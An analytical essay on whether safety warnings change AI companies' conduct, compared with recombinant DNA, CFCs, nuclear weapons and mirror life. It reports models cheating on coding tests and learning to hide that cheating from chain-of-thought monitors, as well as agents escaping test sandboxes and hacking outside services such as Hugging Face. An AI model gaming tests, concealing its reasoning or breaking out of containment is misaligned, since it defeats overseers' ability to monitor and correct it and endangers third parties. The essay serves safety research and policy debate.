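Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He changed his mind mainly because language models worked so well. He had long assumed that making neural networks more like the brain would improve them, but he began to suspect that the networks already had a better way of learning than the brain. Thousands of copies of a model can also share what each one learns, which people can't do. He left Google that May, at 75, so that he could speak about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he had until then avoided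 criticising in public. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it. He has since given many talks and interviews, but hasn't taken up technical work on safety.

Bengio had known the arguments for years. He has written that he didn't take them seriously enough, partly because human-level AI seemed far off and partly because it is uncomfortable to think that one's own work may do harm. Using ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and thinking about the future of his children and grandchild changed his mind. He signed an open letter calling for a pause, moved his own research into safety, led the international report on AI safety, and in 2025 founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the Scientist AI described earlier.

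Both men changed their minds because they saw what the systems could do, not because of a new warning. Arguments they had set aside began to look urgent. The old warnings may still have mattered, since most people who tried ChatGPT that winter saw a clever toy or a business opportunity, while Bengio already knew a more worrying explanation. But LeCun knew the same arguments, saw the same systems and continued to dismiss the fear of extinction.

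The two men could also afford to act. Hinton was past the usual age of retirement, and Bengio was a professor whose salary didn't depend on selling AI. A 30-year-old engineer with a mortgage and unsold shares in an AI company has more to lose. Hinton and Bengio also still had to persuade other people. In 2026 both were among 22 scholars who warned that AI might soon improve itself very rapidly, according to the Chinese news site Sina (2026). They wouldn't have needed to do this if their earlier warnings had worked.

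### When training adds to both sides

Some organisations try to change people's careers directly by training them for safety research. MATS, one of the main programmes, takes people already interested in safety and pairs them with experienced researchers. A critic can object that some participants will use the training to get jobs in capabilities research.

A defender of the programme answered with invented numbers. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If the programme then sends 500 people into each field, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio improves to 7:1. The defender thought it was very pessimistic to assume that half of the trainees would go into capabilities.

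The arithmetic is right, but the ratio improves only because safety research started so small. Adding 500 people to each field makes safety research 50% bigger and capabilities research 5% bigger. By the earlier rule of thumb, safety research then goes 13% faster and capabilities research 1.5% faster. If AGI was ten years away, it would now arrive seven or eight weeks sooner. The ratio would improve even if the programme sent 4,000 people into capabilities along with its 500 in safety, since 14,000 to 1,500 is about 9:1.

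The programme helps if safety research needs more people, but does some harm if it needs more calendar time, as Soares believes it does. In his example, AGI is 26 years away and researchers finish the sequential work with only a year to spare. One such programme would use up about four and a half months of that year. Three would bring AGI forward by almost 13 months, so the sequential work would not be finished in time, although the ratio would have improved to 4.6:1.

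The calculation also assumes that none of the 1,000 trainees would otherwise have worked in AI. If 600 of them had been heading for capabilities jobs anyway, the programme would have moved 100 people out of capabilities work and slowed it slightly.

MATS's real figures are much better than the invented ones. By one count, 49% of its former participants were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI, another 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were in capabilities. Someone from the programme, who based the estimate on following people's careers over time, gave a less favourable ratio of eight people in safety to one in capabilities. On these figures, a programme that put 500 people into safety jobs would put between 14 and 63 into capabilities. If AGI were ten years away, the programme would make it arrive between two days and a week sooner.

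These averages could mislead if a few people matter far more than the rest. In the same discussion, one person argued that if you count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as results of earlier efforts to recruit people to the cause, those efforts have probably done more harm than good. Another replied that you would then have to count everything else the movement achieved, including giving people somewhere to turn when AI frightens them. A third questioned whether all the jobs counted as "safety" in the ratio deserved that label, because work that makes today's models reliable enough to sell may speed up AI without helping anyone control a much more capable system.

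## What have AI companies done when told something was unsafe?

Warnings have asked AI companies for anything from leaving out one step of training to giving up development altogether. Companies have generally been more likely to comply when they had less to give up, as the incentive model described earlier would predict. But accidents, lawmakers, rivals and staff were usually putting pressure on the companies at the same time, and most accounts of why a company acted come from the company itself.

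### Leaving the chain of thought alone

The least demanding request was for companies to resist the temptation to train a model to keep signs of bad behaviour out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Models often write their plans there. For example, a coding model may write that it is going to tamper with a test before it does so.

*CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and look for cheating on coding tasks. This could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers then penalised an agent in training whenever a monitor caught it cheating. A little of this training made the agent more capable and better behaved, but with more of it, the agent kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

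An example with invented rewards shows why. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for code that passes the tests and loses 0.8 if its reasoning mentions cheating. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, so they earn 0.4 on average. Cheating always passes, but it earns 0.2 if the reasoning mentions it and the full point if it doesn't. Honest work earns more than open cheating, so the agent improves as long as it hardly ever cheats silently. But training strengthens whatever earns most, so once the agent has cheated silently a few times by chance, it will do so more often. Without the deduction, silent cheating would earn no more than open cheating.

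*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) described the chance to read models' reasoning as new and fragile, and urged developers not to lose it through careless training. It offered no substitute for the training it warned against. A developer who followed the advice would have to tolerate some cheating by its models in order to keep seeing it.

At least two companies say they follow this advice. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August 2026 that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Dragan and Popa (2026) write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Pachocki and Anca Dragan were among the 40 or so researchers who signed the 2025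 paper, along with others from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The companies were therefore taking advice from their own senior staff, and most outsiders would find it much harder to get a warning heeded.

Google also made the mistake once, by accident, and published the result. In a small training run outside any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the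 penalty caused the change.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, the silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46 and the open ones fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the wording of the model's reasoning would have thought it was going well.

Even a developer that follows the warning may lose the ability to monitor its models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways that monitoring can fail: the reasoning may leave out what the monitor needs, it may be illegible, or the monitor may misread a clear statement. The first is the most serious because a better monitor can't recover missing information, and recent models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning. The paper, published more than a year after the warning, reports some success in training models to keep their reasoning informative, but leaves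 open how well this survives further training.

Cheng also notes that when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew it was better than any other current model at controlling the content of its own chain of thought, because the test for this didn't exist yet.

Companies had their own reasons not to penalize reasoning in the chain of thought. Cheating makes coding models worse products, and written reasoning helps engineers catch it. OpenAI had found the problem in its own experiments, so it might have changed its practice without publishing anything. Still, the warning probably steered development somewhat. The penalty seems to work at first, and more developers would presumably have used it on purpose if there were no published evidence of what happens later.

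### Giving up some hacking ability

The Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's frank account of the reduction unusual for a product launch.

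The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. An attacker who can try again loses even less. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, at least one of two attempts at 81% would succeed 96% of the time, better than one attempt at 90.5%. In practice, failures probably cluster on the hardest targets, so a second attempt would help less than this. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so leaving material out at that stage could not remove abilities K3 already had. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in.

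Weakening the model doesn't seem to have hurt its other abilities much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scores 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't check the 90.5% figure because Moonshot published only the weakened version.

Before Moonshot acted, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. The risk is irreversible because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Critics expect developers to ignore warnings that only say something is unsafe, as this one did, but Moonshot acted in line with it.

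Moonshot also had other reasons to act. In August 2026 Kimi K3 had escaped a secure test environment in Britain through a configuration flaw and reached the internet, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable and of having access to chips that fall under American export controls. A company facing such accusations has something to gain from looking responsible. The decision also came amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and customers and officials in China may well share those fears.

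Moonshot also had an obvious remedy. It could leave out some of the training data and keep nearly everything else that made K3.1 Pro valuable, so nobody had to invent a safe alternative. The case is therefore weak evidence of how companies respond to warnings that come without an obvious remedy.

Moonshot's choice may not have a lasting effect on the field as a whole. The AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months. Unless other open-weight developers make the same choice, one of them will probably soon publish a model with the skill that Moonshot held back.

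### Stopping for a few weeks

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work several times in 2026. Forlini reports that the pause OpenAI announced in August was the first time it had stopped parts of its development over safety. The order of events helps separate the effect of research from the effect of accidents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other outside services | Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet |
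| 7 August | Tests could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking ability | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI cited both of these developments | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer |
| 20 September to 1 October | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

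Accidents clearly prompted the first and last of these. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called the July break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) likewise traces the September pause to the model that got online.

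People had been warning for years that agents might escape their developers' control, yet before July OpenAI closely monitored only the work it considered most dangerous. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests (Fortune, 2026). Within weeks, OpenAI was requiring much wider monitoring and stronger isolation of its test environments. It could evidently have taken these precautions earlier, but the general warnings had not led it to do so.

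The Astra decision is better evidence for the influence of research, because Astra had not broken into anything. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded from its own evaluations and experts' assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability. This finding neither established that Astra was dangerous nor offered a safer design. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is how the if-then commitments described earlier are supposed to work. Most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical.

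However, the test result came only 17 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the result and the break-in as reasons for the added urgency, but the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It is unclear whether OpenAI would have kept its promise so readily without the break-in.

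There were other pressures too. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might dislike another break-in more than a short delay. Several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that some members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Part of the stoppage was for engineering reasons, since OpenAI had to move each piece of work to a more secure system before resuming it.

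Anthropic provides a rough comparison with OpenAI. It faced the same general warnings and competition and similar pressure from lawmakers, and its models had also got into outside systems during tests. But days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic reported that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. General warnings and an accident together were therefore not enough to make every company pause. Two differences may explain OpenAI's choice. Its models had escaped from a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's had internet access by mistake, and one of OpenAI's test results had exceeded a limit in its own rules. A comparison of only two companies can't show which difference mattered more, or whether Anthropic simply had better safeguards.

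The pauses were short and stopped only part of OpenAI's development. The two dated pauses add up to about 25 days, and work on products and smaller training runs continued throughout. The monitoring may be a larger burden in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, so a year of monitoring would use about as much computing power as 73 days of that work.

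OpenAI has also barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also describes a review that each model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff and then to release. Outside reviews of companies' monitoring have found gaps, so these rules may be less effective in practice than they are as written. If they work, they are a more lasting form of steering than the pauses. By mid-November OpenAI had released a newer version of the delayed model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world.

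### Being asked to stop altogether

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. No leading company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

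That April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, which met part of the letter's request. But he also criticised the letter and gave no sign that it had changed his plans. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, and may have held off because it was not ready to train a successor rather than because of the letter.

The letter may have had slower effects. Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with the Preparedness Framework, which slowed its work on Astra in 2026. The alarm of 2023 may have contributed to that delay. But the British government had also asked companies to set out their safety policies before its summit that November, and some of the companies' staff had wanted such policies for years. The success of ChatGPT could have caused both the letter and the policies.

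The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Such a ban would come from governments, so the statement didn't really depend on companies' consent. No government has imposed one.

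That same autumn, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It reached the goal by its own measures, according to Fortune (2026), and by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. Even so, OpenAI was deliberately pursuing AI that speeds up AI research, which many people who fear superintelligence regard as the quickest way to reach it.

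In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, mainly citing its rivals. In June, it called for a way to pause that companies could verify, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Competition could plausibly explain why it dropped the promise, but so could money or growing confidence in its own safeguards.

OpenAI's August pause was a small test of these explanations. If rivals were the only obstacle, Anthropic should have been more willing to slow down when its main rival did. Instead it said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, which suggests that confidence played a part. But the test is weak because OpenAI's pause was short and partial, and Anthropic could not verify it. Cheng also noticed that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals contained no goal for alignment, though this may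 mean little because the roadmap promises to cover only some of the company's priorities.

Companies were much friendlier to a request that required no immediate sacrifice. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asks only for help in building the means to slow down. It does not ask for a stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. OpenAI endorsed the statement and said that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Meta's chief scientist also signed it. On the same day, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

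The statement came out days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so an accident probably explains much of its success. Companies could also support it and continue at full speed until an agreement existed. Their support could still be sincere, since a company that would gladly slow down with everyone else, but not alone, would behave this way. A company that expected no agreement ever to be reached would do the same.

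By November the doubts had spread further inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The employees giving these warnings had access to the models and had built some of them. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but neither agreed to stop training.

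Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but a company might do it for other reasons, such as a model being too expensive to offer to customers or more valuable for doing research than as a product. Internal-only use would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during internal testing. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

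### Whether the law gave warnings more force

In the incentive model, a rule with a penalty could change a developer's choice where a warning alone could not. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

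| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

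These laws mostly make companies disclose what they do. None of them requires a company to stop when a researcher shows that its model is dangerous. California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This may be another reason for OpenAI's caution over Astra, since by August 2026 breaking its own rules could also have meant breaking the law.

But companies still write their own rules, and California lets them change those rules if they publish their reasons. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the month after the law took effect. OpenAI followed its framework in August but announced that it would revise it. The law can therefore hold a company to a strict promise only until the company drops or weakens it. It may even encourage vaguer promises, since they are harder to break.

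The fines are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but its law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. Experts told Fortune that the computing power alone for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company that would lose billions by delaying a model would not delay it to avoid such a fine.

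The reporting duties may do more for people who issue warnings. Incident reports can show whether a danger researchers predicted is occurring, and auditors will be able to see evidence that outsiders can't. California's whistleblower rules protect employees who report concerns to the authorities. These measures make warnings better informed and harder to dismiss, but leave the decision with the company. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, so nobody knows how well they will work.

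The three laws require companies to disclose their plans, but the laws' sponsors don't seem to think this is enough. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind all three asked the frontier companies to agree immediately on a voluntary common pace, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts of this kind were "likely the only mechanisms" able to prevent a catastrophe. Stricter laws have been hard to enact. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to test their models and keep the ability to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it.

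Warnings might also gain force through older law. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Published research is directly relevant to whether an accident was foreseeable. If the court accepts the argument, a paper that only describes how agents might escape could make it more expensive for a developer to let agents escape, even if the developer never believed the paper.

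## When have warnings stopped or redirected work in other sciences?

AI companies have been responding to warnings for only a few years. Most cases from biology, chemistry and nuclear physics have had longer to play out, and their outcomes differed widely. One warning led to a worldwide pause in research, while another encouraged a government to build the weapon its scientists feared.

### Recombinant DNA

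In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment "until attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards", in a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one type used animal tumour viruses and the other could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The letter's 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the recombinant DNA technique the year before. Many scientists protested,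 but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

The letter proposed no safer way to do the experiments, but its authors planned a conference to find one. In February 1975, during the pause, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Nobody had bred such bacteria yet, so some experiments had to wait another year or more.

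The scientists gave up very little. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered a small part of their research, and rivals had little to gain by cheating because journals and funders would have found out. The participants at Asilomar also limited themselves to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people, which would have been much harder to agree on. A warning can steer research even when it turns out to be exaggerated. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed most of them over the next few years as the dangers came to look much smaller than people had feared.

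### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Sunlight there would break the gases apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it in a second reaction and can react with ozone again, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

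Molina and Rowland didn't make CFCs, and CFC manufacturers attacked their theory. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence showed a danger.

Replacing CFCs in spray cans was easy. Manufacturers could use butane, which was cheaper though flammable, or fit a pump. Many American companies switched before the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners, because no other known gas was as cheap, safe to breathe and hard to burn. The growing use of these appliances brought world CFC production back close to its 1974 level by the mid-1980s. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but wound down the search around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely.

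In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The next year DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to roughly halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened this to a complete phase-out.

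The existence of substitutes only partly explains why governments signed the Montreal Protocol. When they signed, replacements for the CFCs in refrigerators were still years from sale, and the treaty created the market that made them worth developing. This fits the incentive model described earlier, in which a safe version may stay unused until a rule makes the unsafe one more expensive. Governments seem to have needed only a believable prospect of an alternative, though they would probably have hesitated to sign if DuPont had told them that nothing could ever replace CFCs.

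*Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, reports on a panel where two speakers discussed the Montreal Protocol. They cited it as a case where countries complied because they all benefited, and not only because of formal accountability. But the treaty could also be enforced to some extent, because members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and anyone can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

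### The atomic bomb

Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that splitting uranium atoms might release enough energy for a bomb. He asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject so that Germany wouldn't learn from them. A group in Paris refused, and in April it published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a new explosive.

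Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In 1940 American physicists persuaded journals to hold back papers on fission, and Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result for graphite and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much their reliance on heavy water delayed them.

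Szilard had meanwhile drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. It warned that bombs of a new type might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. It also asked the government to help speed up American research, so it combined the warning with a proposal to build such bombs.

The letter probably mattered less than its fame suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first provided $6,000 for experiments. The US committed to a huge programme only after British scientists calculated in 1941 that a bomb needed just a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium. That calculation was a technical result rather than a warning about who might build a bomb.

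By the end of 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed. Fear of a German bomb had helped start the Allied programme, but the work continued without it.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials then asked a committee of scientists whether the US should rush to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee, and Fermi was a member. All eight members present advised against it. Six of them wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build one. The US could check compliance by watching for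 tests.

As an alternative to the hydrogen bomb, the committee recommended making more atomic bombs and a greater variety of them, which most members thought would be enough to deter a Soviet attack. President Truman overruled the committee three months later, after his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb too.

Few scientists have had better standing than these. They had built the atomic bomb and were advising the government from inside, yet the government still rejected their advice. Their case challenges the view that AI developers would listen to safety researchers with enough technical achievements. Officials also cited Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb when they revoked his security clearance in 1954.

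The committee had also expressed doubt that the bomb would work, which made its advice easier to reject later. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, and Oppenheimer stopped resisting, although the moral objection still applied.

Following the advice might not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, thought the US could safely have waited anyway, since its large stock of atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up. If both were right, following the committee's advice would have delayed the hydrogen bomb by a few years at little risk.

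### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and bacteria-killing viruses recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. They might therefore fail to stop a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems.

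*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts how some scientists warned in 1992 that anyone thinking of making mirror organisms should consider the matter in detail before starting. The warning evidently didn't deter funders. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to researchers who wanted "to design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported similar work.

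The warning that got attention was *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in December 2024. Its 38 authors included specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology. Some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and two of the authors write in Think Global Health that some had spent years working towards the technology. Most of the group initially doubted that the technology could be very dangerous.

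Adamala and colleagues considered whether mirror bacteria could be made safe. Scientists could design a bacterium that needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but it might evolve to live without it, and anyone who had the bacterium could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some places but not whole ecosystems. The group therefore concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with safeguards, unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe.

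The group that warned against making mirror bacteria saw no safe way to build them, but researchers could still get most of what they wanted. The main practical reason to make a mirror bacterium would be to produce mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can already make these molecules by other means, and the group proposed no new restrictions on that research.

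Scientific and official bodies responded within months. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the analysis and supported its key findings. Relman was also one of the warning's 38 authors. Participants at a 2025 conference at Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it wouldn't pose severe risks. Ireland reports that several American funders ruled out paying for such work and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for countries to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could cross them.

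The firmest measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which in July 2026 prohibited federal funding for a class of dangerous research. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that class. The policy doesn't bind private laboratories that take no federal money, though doing this research may make it harder for them to get federal funding later. Stopping all such work would require a new law.

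According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), no research group was known to be trying to create mirror life that same month. This isn't yet much of a success. Most estimates put the ability to make it 10 to 30 years away, so there would be no mirror bacteria in 2026 even without the warning. Better evidence of the warning's effect is that some researchers gave up a goal they had held for years, and funders who might have paid for the work now won't. The published warning may deserve only part of the credit for this, because some of the researchers changed their minds while working on the analysis, before the public heard about it.

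Experts also agree less about research that is useful but brings mirror bacteria closer. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce and remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a living cell. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant at a September 2025 workshop thought a mirror ribosome might be a red line, while another thought it was premature to choose measures for reducing the risk. Participants' views also varied on how mirror cells would fare in nature. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune systems is less certain. Fady's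 organisation is offering grants for experiments to test for immune evasion without making anything dangerous.

GESDA asks who funds the warnings. Public agencies funded the early science, while the recent warnings have been associated with philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk. Those funders may have chosen to support the most worried scientists, which makes independent reviews like the German one more valuable.

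### How AI compares

| Case | Who warned | Was there an alternative? | Cost of stopping | Were rivals racing? | Who could enforce a stop? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Practitioners, including the inventors | Not at first; containment followed | Some experiments delayed for months | Only for scientific credit | Funders, journals and colleagues | Scientists paused, then resumed under rules |
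| CFCs, 1974 | Chemists outside the industry | Yes for sprays, only in prospect for refrigerators | Low for sprays, high for refrigerators | Companies competed for sales | Governments, through a treaty | Countries phased CFCs out |
| Atomic bomb, 1939 | Practitioners | The letter proposed faster research | Possible defeat by Germany | They believed so | Nobody, across enemy lines | The US eventually built the bomb |
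| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Practitioners advising the government | Yes, more atomic bombs | Possible loss of military advantage | Yes | The president, but only in the US | Truman went ahead |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Practitioners and other scientists | Yes, for making mirror molecules | Low | None known | Funders, and governments in part | Funders withdrew support |
| Frontier AI | Practitioners and outsiders | Disputed | Very high | Yes | Governments at home, hardly anyone abroad | Companies added safeguards and paused briefly |

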